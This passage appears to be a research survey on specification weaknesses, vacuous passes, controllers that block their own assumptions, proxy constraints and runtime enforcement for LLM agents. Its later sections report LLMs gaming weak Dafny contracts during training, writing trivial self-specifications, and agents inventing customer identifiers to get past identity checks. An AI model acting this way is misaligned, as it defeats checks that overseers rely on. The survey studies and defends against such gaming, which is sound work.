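A tool can test the request formula for vacuity by replacing *grant* with "false" and checking again. The altered formula requires every request to lead to something impossible, so it holds only if no request ever arrives. If it passes, the original pass was vacuous. No other replacement needs a test, because "false" is the hardest to satisfy. Beer and colleagues introduced an efficient check of this kind for a restricted class of formulas in 1997, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to richer ones two years later. The check takes roughly as much computation as ordinary model checking multiplied by the length of the formula, and can take much more if the part under test occurs several times.

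Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't regard every vacuous pass they find as a problem. For instance, a rule about power failures passes vacuously on a model that deliberately leaves them out. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* covers vacuity that comes from the specification itself. If a specification contains both the request formula and "no request ever arrives", the request formula adds nothing, whatever the system is.

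*Sanity Checks in Formal Verification* (2006) explains that vacuity detection alters the specification, whereas *coverage* analysis alters the system. In Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi's *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, a tool flips one output in one state of the design and checks the design again. If it still passes, the specification doesn't determine that output in that state. The tool can also fix an internal signal at 0 or 1 throughout a circuit. For example, an arbiter that never grants anything satisfies a specification whose only rule is that two clients never hold grants at the same time. Switching on one grant in any state still satisfies the rule, which shows that the specification doesn't determine when to grant.

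Low coverage can also mean that the design contains redundant parts. High coverage doesn't show that the specification is complete, because the method alters only what the design already contains, so it can't detect a function that both the specification and the design omit. Chockler and colleagues think such joint omissions are likely, because the designer often writes the specification too. The same concern applies when one LLM writes both.

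For programs, a common test inserts `assert false` at various points. If the verifier proves it, either the assumptions at that point are contradictory or the program can never get there. Tomb and Joshi extract more information from a single proof. They label every statement and every part of the contract, and the solver returns the labels it used. A claim whose label is missing has a vacuous proof, like the claim about 45. A missing assumption is unnecessary, and a missing program statement is either unreachable or unconstrained. In the binary search, the labels for the return statements are missing. The label for the precondition that the list is sorted is also missing, because staying within the list's bounds doesn't depend on its order.

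The solver may list labels that the proof didn't need, so the method can overlook a gap. Tomb and Joshi say this has caused no trouble in practice, though they haven't measured it systematically. On a large body of industrial Dafny code, the analysis added only modest computing time.

### Controllers that break their own assumptions

In reactive synthesis, a tool builds a controller by treating the task as an endless game. At each step, the environment chooses the inputs and the controller chooses the outputs. A controller is correct if it meets the specification whatever inputs the environment chooses.

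Often no controller can satisfy a specification in every environment. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) describes a hardware specification in which every request must eventually get a grant, but no grant may come in the step after a cancel signal. An environment that cancels at every step makes grants impossible, so the designers have to assume something about the environment. The simplest assumption is that cancel never arrives, but a controller built on it would ignore cancel signals. It is enough to make the milder assumption that after each request, there is eventually a step with either a grant or no cancel signal. Chatterjee and colleagues found infinitely many assumptions that would work, and it was hard to say which was best.

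The specification now has the form "assumptions imply guarantees", so a system can also satisfy it by making an assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* compares this to a coach who promises a team's owners a win, provided that no player is injured during the match. The coach can keep this promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

A formula from the same paper shows how this works in logic. Here $r$ is a request, $g$ is a grant, $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step", and $\neg r\,\mathbf{W}\,g$ means that no request arrives before a grant, even if the grant never comes:

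$$\big(\mathbf{GF}\,r \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}(r \to \mathbf{X}(\neg r\,\mathbf{W}\,g))\big) \;\to\; \mathbf{G}(r \to \mathbf{X}\,g)$$

The assumptions are that requests never stop permanently, and that after each request the environment waits for a grant before making another. The guarantee is that every request gets a grant at the next step.

A controller that never grants anything also satisfies the specification vacuously, but here the controller itself makes the assumptions fail. If the environment never makes a request, or makes one and then waits forever for a grant, the first assumption fails because requests don't keep coming. If the environment asks again while waiting, the second assumption fails. The assumptions are therefore false on every possible run, so the implication is true and the controller is correct.

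Some tools partly close this loophole. Many use GR(1), a class of specifications for which synthesis is comparatively fast. GR(1) requires the controller to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. The controller that never grants now fails, because it misses a grant before the environment has broken any safety assumption. But if the guarantee requires only that each request *eventually* gets a grant, the controller has not definitely violated it at any step, so the same controller passes again.

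*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* sets out four goals for a good controller. It should be correct, meeting the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold. It shouldn't be lazy. If an air traffic system can assume at most 100 planes and a 101st arrives, it should still serve as many as it can, although a specification requiring only that the assumptions imply the guarantees would let it serve none. It should never give up, trying for the guarantees even when a hostile environment could prevent them, because the real environment may not be hostile. It should also cooperate by allowing or helping the environment to meet the assumptions. The plain implication ensures only the first goal, and none of the eleven approaches the paper compares achieves all four.

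The paper expresses these preferences as scores, in which only the order within each column matters:

| Outcome | Plain implication | Rewarding guarantees | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and guarantees both hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Only the assumptions hold | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither holds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When a controller breaks the assumptions and then fails to deliver the guarantees, the outcome ties for best under the plain implication but is the worst under the cooperative scoring.

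Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) say in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that satisfy a specification without doing the job, and they demonstrate this with a tool called slugs. Their example is a maze with two rows of three cells, whose walls allow movement between the rows only in the middle column. A robot starts at the lower right and has to keep returning to that corner and to the upper left. A second robot shares the maze and could block the passage forever, so the specification assumes that it keeps returning to the lower left and upper right corners.

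The robots are supposed to take turns in the passage. Under the controller that slugs produced, if the second robot doesn't move at the start, the first one parks in the middle passage and stays there. If the second robot goes up through the passage, the first drives to the lower left, which is one of the second robot's corners, and stays there. In both cases, the second robot can't keep returning to both corners, so the assumption is false and the controller satisfies the specification even though the first robot never reaches the upper left.

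Majumdar and colleagues ran the standard algorithm on five mazes of different sizes, and it returned a blocking controller for each. The blocking controllers were also much smaller than ones that let both robots do their jobs, with 10 states versus 46 in the smallest maze and 64 versus 5,799 in a maze with twenty rows. A search that favours simple solutions would tend to find the blocking ones. These results come from one family of puzzles, but the loophole is in the formula, so a verifier would accept the same controller from an LLM.

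### Leaving the environment a way to succeed

The remedy that Majumdar and colleagues propose is an extra requirement, which they call non-conflictingness. At every point in a run, the environment must still have some way to continue that fulfils its liveness assumptions. Let $L_f$ be the set of infinite runs that can occur under controller $f$, let $L_A$ be the runs that meet the assumptions, and let pfx give all the finite beginnings of a set of runs. The requirement is

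$$\mathrm{pfx}(L_f) = \mathrm{pfx}(L_f \cap L_A)$$

However a run under the controller begins, there must therefore be some way for it to continue so that the assumptions hold. In the maze, parking in the passage fails this test because it leaves the second robot no route to its upper corner. If a controller passes the test and satisfies the original implication, and the environment always meets the assumptions when it can, then both the assumptions and the guarantees hold.

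Designers can't get this effect by adding another formula of the usual kind, because those formulas apply to one run at a time. Suppose the second robot never reaches its corner in some run. It may have had a route and not taken it, or the first robot may have blocked every route. The run can look the same in both cases, which differ in what else could have happened. The requirement has to be built into the synthesis algorithm or expressed in a logic that can describe alternative futures.

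In theory, the new algorithm's running time grows with the size of the problem at the same rate as the standard one's. In the mazes, it was about ten times slower, taking 201 seconds instead of 21 on the twenty-row maze. This is partly because cooperating is harder than blocking. When Majumdar and colleagues made blocking impossible by letting the second robot jump over the first, the two algorithms produced controllers of more similar size. The new algorithm was still slower, taking 163 seconds instead of 37 for twenty rows.

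The remedy also assumes the environment can take whatever route the controller leaves open. If the second robot has to return to the lower left to recharge before it can go to the upper right, the "cooperative" controller may still block it, because the model doesn't include batteries. Majumdar and colleagues didn't resolve what to do when every correct controller has to block the environment to some extent, and they didn't cover specifications outside GR(1).

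A simpler precaution is to check beforehand whether the environment could meet its assumptions whatever the controller does. A synthesis tool can test this by swapping the roles of the controller and the environment. If the environment passes, no controller can force the assumptions to fail. But this condition is strong, and the maze doesn't meet it because either robot can obstruct the other.

Raju, Ehlers and Topcu (2021) still described the available fixes as partial in *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory*. Their approach assumes nothing about the environment's goals, only that its behaviour follows a rule with limited memory. In their example, a robot needs to reach one of three charging stations in a workspace it shares with a person. If the person's behaviour needs only three memory states, it can block at most two stations, and the robot can find a free one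 by watching. The robot can't make the memory assumption false by getting in the person's way. However, four states are enough to block all three stations, and finding controllers that work under this assumption is computationally hard in general.

### Ranking the controllers that remain

Quantitative synthesis keeps the logical specification as a hard requirement and uses a score to choose among the controllers that satisfy it. In 2009, for example, Bloem and colleagues used such a ranking to prefer the arbiter that makes the fewest unnecessary grants. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes building a score by first giving each run a penalty, such as the average penalty of its events. The penalties are then combined by taking either the worst run or an average weighted by how likely each run is.

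Counting violations can discourage synthesis from producing systems that stop doing their job once an assumption fails. Suppose a system must grant two kinds of request immediately but never both at once, on the assumption that the two requests never arrive together. If the specification requires only that the assumptions imply the guarantees, a single simultaneous arrival lets the system ignore every request from then on. Robust synthesis counts the steps at which the environment breaks the assumptions and the steps at which the system breaks its guarantees, and keeps the second number small relative to the first. A system that drops one request and then carries on normally scores far better than one that stops granting requests. This method works only for safety properties.

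Ranking controllers may not eliminate those that prevent their own assumptions from holding. The controller that never grants satisfies the request specification above and makes no unnecessary grants, so a score that penalises only unnecessary grants would rank it first. The score would also have to reward answering requests, which the guarantee was supposed to ensure.

### Scenarios that must remain possible

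Chockler and colleagues point out that a system with no behaviour satisfies any property that must hold on every run. A designer who wants the system to do something has to specify that certain runs exist.

*Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (Cunha, 2026) combines both kinds of requirement in a tool called Foundry. An LLM connects ready-made software components by writing rules called reactions, and a model checker tests the result. One application has a queue that sets aside messages it failed to process, called dead messages, and a component that labels messages. The invariant is that no dead message carries the label "sensitive", because engineers often copy dead messages to less protected storage. When an action breaks the invariant, a reaction must either repair it or raise an error, which in effect forbids the action. Foundry also rejects designs that react when the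 invariant already holds, so a design can't forbid everything, but it can still forbid every action that would break the invariant.

Given only the invariant, GPT-5.5 produced a verified design for this application in each of three runs, but Cunha judged all three implausible. One design prevented anyone from labeling a dead message as sensitive, so the sensitive data would stay in the queue unmarked. The other two removed the label, which declassified the data. All six designs for two other applications were plausible, but no two for the same application were alike.

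Cunha then added scenarios, which are short sequences of actions that the design must either allow or exclude. In one required scenario for the queue, a user submits a message, processing fails, someone labels the message as sensitive, and the system retries it. The model checker tests the claim that no run can begin this way and then settle with no repair outstanding. For a required scenario, the designer wants this claim to fail, because the counterexample is a run in which the scenario happens.

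The design that forbids the labelling has no such run, because its error never clears. The designs that remove the label also fail, because their next action after the labelling must be to remove the label, not to retry. Given this scenario and one forbidden scenario, GPT-5.5 produced the intended design on its first attempt.

In the main comparison, Cunha defined twelve intended designs across the three applications and ran the synthesis three times for each. All three runs produced the intended design in 10 of the 12 cases when a minimal set of scenarios guided the LLM, and in 8 when a written description did. After one round of revisions, scenarios succeeded in all 12 cases and descriptions in 11. Claude Fable 5, run once per case with the initial scenarios, produced all 12 intended designs.

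The two initial failures with scenarios came from reading the examples too literally. In one, the system was supposed to retry all the other dead messages and then delete the sensitive one. Scenarios can only give examples of "all", which a description can state directly. This scenario contained two dead messages, and GPT-5.5 wrote a rule that worked only when there were exactly two. Adding a scenario with three fixed this in every run.

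Choosing the scenarios also takes work, so Cunha had the LLM propose them and a person mark each as desirable or not. Ten proposals led to the intended design in every run for 5 of the 12 cases, and twenty did so for 9. Most failures occurred because nobody had considered a scenario that mattered.

These are small experiments. Cunha designed the applications and judged by hand whether each result matched the intention, and the model checker considered at most three objects of each type and ten steps. A required scenario is also a weak requirement, since only one suitable run has to exist. A queue that may either retry a newly labelled message or delete it would pass the required scenario above, even if in practice it always deleted the message.

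## Constraints that stand in for a goal nobody can state

A *proxy constraint* is a checkable condition that designers use in place of a goal they can't state or check directly. For example, they might require that no red light last more than 60 seconds because they want a junction that drivers find tolerable, or that an agent look up a reservation before refunding it because they want refunds handled properly. A verifier can prove that either condition holds, but the designers still have to judge how well it represents the goal.

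Most theory on this question concerns rewards that a system maximises. A system only has to meet a constraint and gains nothing by exceeding it, so some known failures of proxy rewards are milder with constraints.

### Proxies that rise while the goal falls

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a proxy reward *hackable* if some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. They proved that hackability is very hard to avoid when a system can adjust the probabilities of its actions continuously, because an unhackable proxy must then rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. If the system instead chooses from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward always exist, provided at least two policies on the list behave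 differently.

A pass-or-fail constraint is a proxy with two values, 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If designers choose from a finite list of models, the proxy rises only when they replace a failing model with a passing one. It is therefore unhackable exactly when no rejected model scores higher than an admitted one:

$$J(M) \ge J(M') \quad \text{whenever } M \models C \text{ and } M' \not\models C$$

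Apart from ties, this makes $C$ a threshold on $J$, which nobody can write down if $J$ can't be stated. Alignment is a weaker requirement. The junction rules C1–C4 are hackable because they reject the plan with 15-second greens, which serves every vehicle, and admit one that serves only 1,050 an hour. They are still aligned at the lower level of 1,050 vehicles an hour.

The harsher result applies again when training rewards an LLM for passing the check, because training shifts the LLM's probabilities gradually. Suppose an LLM writes plans with 30-second greens 95% of the time and 15-second greens the other 5%. All its plans serve 1,200 vehicles an hour, but only 95% pass. If training leads it to write the plan with greens of 20 and 50 seconds every time, its pass rate rises to 100% but the average number of vehicles served falls to 1,050 an hour. Only a check whose passing models all have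 the same score, and whose failing models all have the same lower score, would rule this out.

### Goals with parts that the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied proxies that leave out part of what people want. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes, but the robot's reward counts only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so once the robot has used up any spare resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. If the robot keeps increasing its reward until the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The paper also gives conditions under which the person's utility falls arbitrarily low.

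Suppose a help desk has ten staff hours a day to divide between answering quickly ($x$) and checking answers ($y$), and the value of the service is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. Maximising speed alone puts all ten hours into $x$, for a value of 3.16. Setting a threshold instead, with $x$ at least 6, leaves four hours free. If the managers spend those on checking, the value is 4.45, close to the maximum of 4.47.

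But the constraint doesn't reserve those hours for checking. A manager who cuts them to save money still meets the constraint, and the value is then 2.45, lower than when speed was maximised. The threshold removed the pressure to take every hour away from checking, but any other pressure, such as the one to cut costs here, can still do that. The constraint therefore guarantees no better a result than ignoring checking would.

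Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that it helps to let the reward refer to every attribute, for example to keep otherwise omitted ones at their present level, and to let the person revise the reward as the robot works. Both changes also apply to constraints. The help desk could require that checking time not fall below its present level, but someone has to realise that checking matters before adding the rule.

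### Raising the pass mark

Suppose a test scores 1,000 candidate designs, and the score matches true quality for 990 of them. The other ten are useless but get the highest scores by exploiting a flaw in the test. If the pass mark is low enough for 500 designs to pass, 2% of those are useless. If only 20 pass, half are useless, and if only ten pass, all are. Raising the pass mark therefore improves the average quality of the accepted designs at first, but eventually lowers it.

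Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply recent mathematical results about this effect to AI training. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Let $S$ be the proxy score and $q$ the pass mark. The results describe what happens to the goal among designs that pass,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,J(M) \mid S(M) \ge q\,]$$

as $q$ rises and fewer designs pass. The outcome depends on the error $S - J$. If extreme values are more common in $J$ than in the error, a higher pass mark keeps helping. If extreme errors are more common, the correlation between $S$ and $J$ among passing designs can fall to zero or become negative. In the worst case, the average $J$ falls without limit.

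These results apply to constraints more directly than the other two do, because they already describe a pass mark. The expression is the same average a designer would use to require that the typical accepted model be good. Drawing designs from a fixed generator until one passes gives exactly this average, however many draws it takes. The share of designs that pass therefore measures the selection pressure, which is low when most designs meet the constraint.

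A fixed threshold keeps the pressure from growing, but designers can increase it by raising the threshold or adding constraints until hardly any outputs pass. Repair loops and training on outputs that pass also add pressure, because they change the generator.

Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in every respect that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They conclude that optimisation needs a limit, since nobody can tell in advance where it starts to do harm. But their mathematical results cover only particular families of probability distributions, and they argue but don't prove that unconstrained respects lead to extreme errors. Many engineering objectives are also bounded. For example, the average number of vehicles the junction serves can't fall below zero, although it could still reach zero.

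### Sampling requirements from a population

Replacing one broad proxy with many specific requirements allows a more positive result. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define a requirement as a loss function, a distribution of situations and a threshold that the average loss must not exceed. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far the car departs from human driving on ordinary roads, while another limits collisions in hazardous situations. Under a single average, better prediction of routine driving could outweigh worse handling of rare hazards. Separate thresholds prevent this because improving on a requirement that is already met gets no extra credit.

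They then treat the requirements as a random sample from a larger population that represents what people want. Let $r_t(M)$ be the average loss of model $M$ on requirement $t$, and $\theta_t$ the threshold, both between 0 and 1. An evaluator draws $n$ requirements and tests the model in $k$ random situations for each, accepting it only if its measured average loss is within the threshold every time. The theorem applies if the model was fixed before the draw and

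$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}, \qquad k \ge \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, either the model fails one of the sampled requirements or

$$P_t\,[\,r_t(M) > \theta_t + \gamma\,] \le \epsilon$$

This means that the model violates at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the population by more than the margin $\gamma$.

The proof uses the fact that a test with $k$ situations detects a violation larger than $\gamma$ at least half the time. If more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of requirements have such violations, each draw exposes one with probability at least $\epsilon/2$. The chance that all $n$ draws miss is therefore at most $e^{-n\epsilon/2}$, which is no more than $\delta$. For 95% confidence that at most 1% of requirements are violated by more than 0.1, the evaluator needs 600 requirements with 35 situations each, or 21,000 tests. A verifier that decides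 each requirement exactly would need only 300 requirements and no margin.

The model must be fixed beforehand, which rules out the usual repair loop. If an LLM has revised a design until it passed 600 requirements, those requirements are no longer an independent sample, and the evaluator has to draw new ones. The evaluator can test several finished candidates on one sample, but the sample must be larger. For twenty candidates, 1,199 requirements are enough for the same confidence about all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a system must *train* on before it meets most of the others.

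A vital requirement can also be among the permitted 1%. A sample of 600 has a 55% chance of missing a requirement that makes up 0.1% of the population. Designers can give such a requirement more weight than its everyday frequency, as with the hazards, but only if they have thought of it.

The guarantee also covers only the population the evaluator samples. If the system's users have other requirements, or if the population contains many near-copies of the same one, a perfect result may mean little. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements from a description of the goal, but warn that the agent might share blind spots with the system under test. The theorem shows that a manageable number of checks can support a claim about a much larger set of requirements, but someone still has to ensure that this set represents the goal.

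### Hard constraints with a soft objective

As in quantitative synthesis, designers can also split the goal into a hard constraint for what they can state precisely and a score for the rest. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, which here are programs that call an LLM or another learned model as they run. A planner LLM writes and revises the program, looking for the one with the highest average reward on training examples among those that meet a given postcondition on every valid input.

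Nobody can prove what the LLM inside the program will output, so SEVerA wraps each call in an *output contract*, a condition that ordinary code can evaluate. The wrapper checks the LLM's output and returns it if it meets the contract. Otherwise the wrapper prompts the LLM again with the conditions that failed, up to five times in the experiments. If every attempt fails, the wrapper runs a *fallback*, a simple program whose output is proven to always meet the contract. Since the contract holds whatever the LLM outputs, Dafny can verify the surrounding program using the contract as an assumption. The proof remains valid even if the LLM is trained further.

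In one task, the agent adds annotations to a Dafny program to help the verifier prove it correct, and is rewarded if the proof succeeds. Agents can cheat by subtly altering the program to make it easier to prove, so the contract requires everything except the annotations to stay the same. The fallback returns the original program, which satisfies the contract but adds no annotations. This fallback succeeds on only 5.1% of programs in the HumanEvalDafny benchmark.

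Banerjee and colleagues compared the full system with a version that lacked the constraints. A Dafny task counts as a success if the proof passes verification and the program is unchanged. The other two tasks are customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow company policy.

| Task | Success without constraints | Violations without constraints | Success with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
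| HumanEvalDafny | 84.8% | 5.1% | 97.0% |
| DafnyBench | 79.2% | 7.9% | 89.1% |
| Airline service | 44.7% | 25.5% | 52.6% |
| Retail service | 49.4% | 10.3% | 53.6% |

With constraints, no task had any violations. Much of the benefit seems to come from the feedback, since a variant that rejected bad answers without explaining why reached only 88.8% on HumanEvalDafny. The service results are less certain because the airline gain is three tasks out of 38.

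The paper also proves that the constraint need not reduce the reward, provided that for each input every compliant output earns more than every non-compliant one and that a compliant fallback exists. The first assumption is essentially Skalse and colleagues' unhackability condition for a pass-or-fail check, applied to the measured reward. It holds in the Dafny tasks, apart from ties, because an altered program earns nothing, but it need not hold in the service tasks, where the constraint applies to each action and the reward to the whole conversation. The theorem covers only the measured reward, so if that reward is a poor proxy for the intended goal, optimising it can still favour bad programs among the compliant ones.

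### Designs at the edge of the permitted set

A constraint changes the outcome of an optimisation by excluding designs that would have scored better, so the search tends to end at the constraint's limit. If traffic at the junction were so heavy that neither road could clear its queue, the plan with the highest flow under the 60-second rule would have 50-second greens, which make every red exactly 60 seconds. A small error in a constraint matters most for designs at its limit.

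Suppose a drone must hover for at least ten minutes, and the model treats all of the battery's listed energy as usable. An optimiser that minimises cost will tend to choose a battery that lasts barely ten minutes in the model. If only 80% of the energy is usable, the real drone will hover for eight minutes.

The 80% figure comes from a quadcopter model in Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*. In that study, GPT-5.5 helped write explicit engineering models for a quadcopter and a line-following robot, and people then corrected the models. A solver searched parts catalogues for the best designs, meaning those that no other permitted design could beat on cost, speed or payload without doing worse on another of the three.

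For the line-following robot, an early version of the model gave 43 best designs. Nineteen of them violated the final version's constraints, and the final version's best designs outperformed the other 24. The final LLM-assisted model differed even more from a separate model built by a human expert. Only 7 of its 34 best designs satisfied all the expert's constraints, largely because the two models treated battery life and power supply differently. Neither model is necessarily right. Wilhelm and colleagues didn't test whether ordinary permitted designs would have held up better than optimal ones, so the result is consistent with the edge effect but doesn't isolate it. Adding a safety margin to each constraint is the obvious precaution, though it would exclude some good designs.

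The same study found the opposite problem when GPT-5.5 chose the parts directly. The LLM received the requirements and the catalogues, but not the explicit constraints or the solver, and produced 30 designs, each aimed at low cost, high speed or high payload. The designs reflected their stated aims, and some scored well on them. But 23 of the 30 violated at least one constraint, and the other seven lacked data needed to check the constraints. For example, many of the quadcopter motors had no listed continuous power. An LLM might use peak power instead, which the motors can't sustain in flight.

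The final models included measurements and assumptions that GPT-5.5 had not seen, so the result partly reflects missing information and doesn't show that GPT-5.5 can't design robots. It does show that when many parts have to fit together, a good score on a stated objective is weak evidence that the design works.

### The cost of enforcement

Enforcing constraints can prevent a system from finishing its job. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specification and enforcement for LLM agents. In one of these studies, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both correctly and safely in most settings. The reviewers give this finding their lowest grade of certainty because it rests on a single study.

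That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on airline and retail requests in τ-bench, which simulates customer service with explicit rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. A task succeeded if the database ended in the right state, and the success was safe only if the agent broke no rules. Agents seldom recovered after a block, with at most 21% of those episodes ending in success and almost none in complex retail tasks. Many violations came from agents that invented a customer's identifier to get past the identity check. The paper describes the 94% figure inconsistently, as a share of non-compliant actions in the abstract and as a share of episodes in the introduction.

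The "verifier" in this study was the same LLM as the agent, with a prompt that listed the rules. After it rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway. The LLMs were also small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters. The experiment therefore tested a fallible verifier that could be overridden, and its result may not apply to a formal check that always blocks proposals that break the rules.

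*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a far better outcome. The system has an LLM write a plan before it acts, with branches for what it may find out. Dafny checks that every path through the plan obeys the policy and that the plan can't get stuck. During execution, a monitor checks each action against the formal rules and blocks violations. The agent also sees the remaining steps of the plan, so it has a permitted way forward after a block. If the planner can't produce a fully verified plan within its retry limit, the system uses a partly verified one, and the monitor still blocks violations.

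Verifying the plan also covers liveness requirements, which a monitor that only blocks actions can't enforce. In one benchmark, an agent that writes a file must later read it back to confirm the result. The plan check establishes that every path to completion includes this step.

Across 207 tasks and four LLMs, Soteria had no violations. It also raised the share of tasks completed without a violation by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative for each LLM and benchmark. The smallest gain was two tasks out of 43, and the largest was for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks. This table compares Soteria with the same LLM under no enforcement:

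| Claude Opus 4.6 | Completed, no enforcement | Completed without violation, no enforcement | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

In the two service benchmarks, Soteria helped the LLM complete more tasks even when violations are ignored. On Toolathlon, which has long tasks with files and documents, total completion fell with Soteria from 30.2% to 18.6%, and from 16.3% to 9.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This drop means useful work was lost if some rules are stricter than the goal requires, but not if every violation makes the result unacceptable.

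The two studies differ in the strength of the LLMs, the kind of check, and what the agent could do after an action was blocked. SEVerA's airline results suggest that small LLMs are not the whole explanation. Without enforcement, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, completed 13.2% of those tasks and broke the policy in 68.4%. With an existing formal monitor called Agent-C, it completed 39.4% with no violations, and with SEVerA it completed 52.6%. A reliable check can evidently raise completion for a weak LLM too, perhaps because many violations were also mistakes that made the task fail.

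The evidence that the plan helps agents recover is less direct. When He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, they added the monitor last, so they never tested it without a plan. Gemini 3 Flash with a plan but no monitor completed 62% of tasks, but only 38% of tasks without a violation. Adding the monitor raised the share completed without a violation to 62%, so blocking did not reduce the number of tasks this LLM completed with a plan. Planning also costs money. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 per airline task with Soteria and $0.32 without enforcement, though on Toolathlon Soteria was cheaper.

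Soteria's perfect conformance is also partly true by definition, because the evaluation counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforced. An LLM drafted those rules from the written policies, and the researchers checked them by hand. While auditing the results, they still had to correct rules that misstated the policy and add others that were missing.

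## Evidence that language models exploit weak specifications

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested how often LLMs pass formal verification or other automatic checks without doing the intended task.

Most of them used reinforcement learning from verifier feedback. The LLM writes a group of answers to each task, and a program scores them. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, an answer with score $r_i$ gets the weight

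$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. If every answer in a group has the same score, the LLM learns nothing from that task. The method needs no human labels, so it can run on a large scale, but a program that meets a weak contract without doing the job gets the same weight as one that does both.

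### A Dafny model trained on weak contracts

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained the open-weight LLM Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write Dafny programs. Each task gave a description, a formal contract and an empty program body. Tan used 618 tasks for training and 265 held-out tasks for evaluation. A program scored 1 if it compiled and verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. The scoring code also compared the contract in each answer with the original, and gave 0 to any program that changed the contract or used a known way to switch off verification, such as `assume false`.

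The mean score on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, and was 0.539 when training ended. Programs that build but don't verify get partial credit, so these scores aren't verification rates. At the peak, between 53% and 58% of the programs verified, depending on how many of the others built. The starting score could mean that 2.2% verified, or that none did and 22% built.

Tan then examined the logged answers to five held-out tasks. The contract for one task, about packing cowbells, required only a non-negative result. The model's program returned 0, and Dafny correctly accepted it. The model had not changed the contract. The fault was in the specification, which did not require the answer to depend on the cowbells.

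In another task, the contract defined a helper function that calculated the remaining area of a farm and required the program's result to equal the function's. The model's program only called that function. Tan counts this as exploitation because the model avoided working out the algorithm. But every program that meets this contract, including the model's, returns the right area. The contract therefore serves a user who wants to know the area, though not a researcher who wants to teach programming.

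The third pattern exploited the scoring rather than a contract. The model converged on standard templates that built without verifying, which earned the 0.1.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from weak contracts. However, the logged answers became shorter and more repetitive during training, which is consistent with the model exploiting them. Opportunities to exploit weak specifications are probably common, since most of the verified Dafny methods in Silva and colleagues' dataset have them.

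The rising score could not have revealed the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of this kind of training does not help detect answers that the verifier wrongly accepted. Its proposed correction requires new information from audits that label some of the answers as correct or incorrect. In small test problems, it reduced exploitation and increased correctness.

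### Filtering the tasks

To remove the weak contracts, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark on how faithfully each contract matched its description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the task was. Only 1,149 tasks passed, including 196 of the 677 from the source of the first experiment's tasks. This is broader evidence of poor contracts than the five logged tasks, but it rests on an LLM's ratings, and the filter also removed tasks for being too easy.

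On the filtered tasks, the 7B model's held-out score rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell back to 0.097. One reason for the difficulty is that training needs groups with mixed results. If each answer passes with probability $p$, a group of $K$ answers is mixed with probability

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

With groups of eight, as in the first experiment, this is 99% for a task the model solves half the time but only 15% for one it solves 2% of the time. Removing easily exploited tasks made the score more meaningful but also removed much of what the model could learn from.

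The thesis also reports an increase from 9.7% to 31.1% on the filtered tasks, but the figures measure different things. The first is the 7B model's final score on a single attempt, including partial credit. The second is the share of tasks that a 30B model verified within four attempts, with Dafny's error messages after each failure. A fairer baseline is the 5.4% that the 30B model verified under the same conditions before training. Tan acknowledges that too many things changed at once to credit the feedback alone. In the logs, 87 of the 90 successes on held-out tasks came on the first try, so the model had mostly learned to write better first drafts. Success still meant passing Dafny, so these programs do the intended job only if the filter kept good contracts.

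### Models that write their own specifications

An LLM that writes its own specification can make it arbitrarily weak. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs existing programs and rewarded them for adding specifications that Dafny could verify. When the reward covered only syntax and verification, the share of specifications that verified rose while their quality kept falling. The LLMs left out clauses they could not get Dafny to verify and wrote trivial ones instead.

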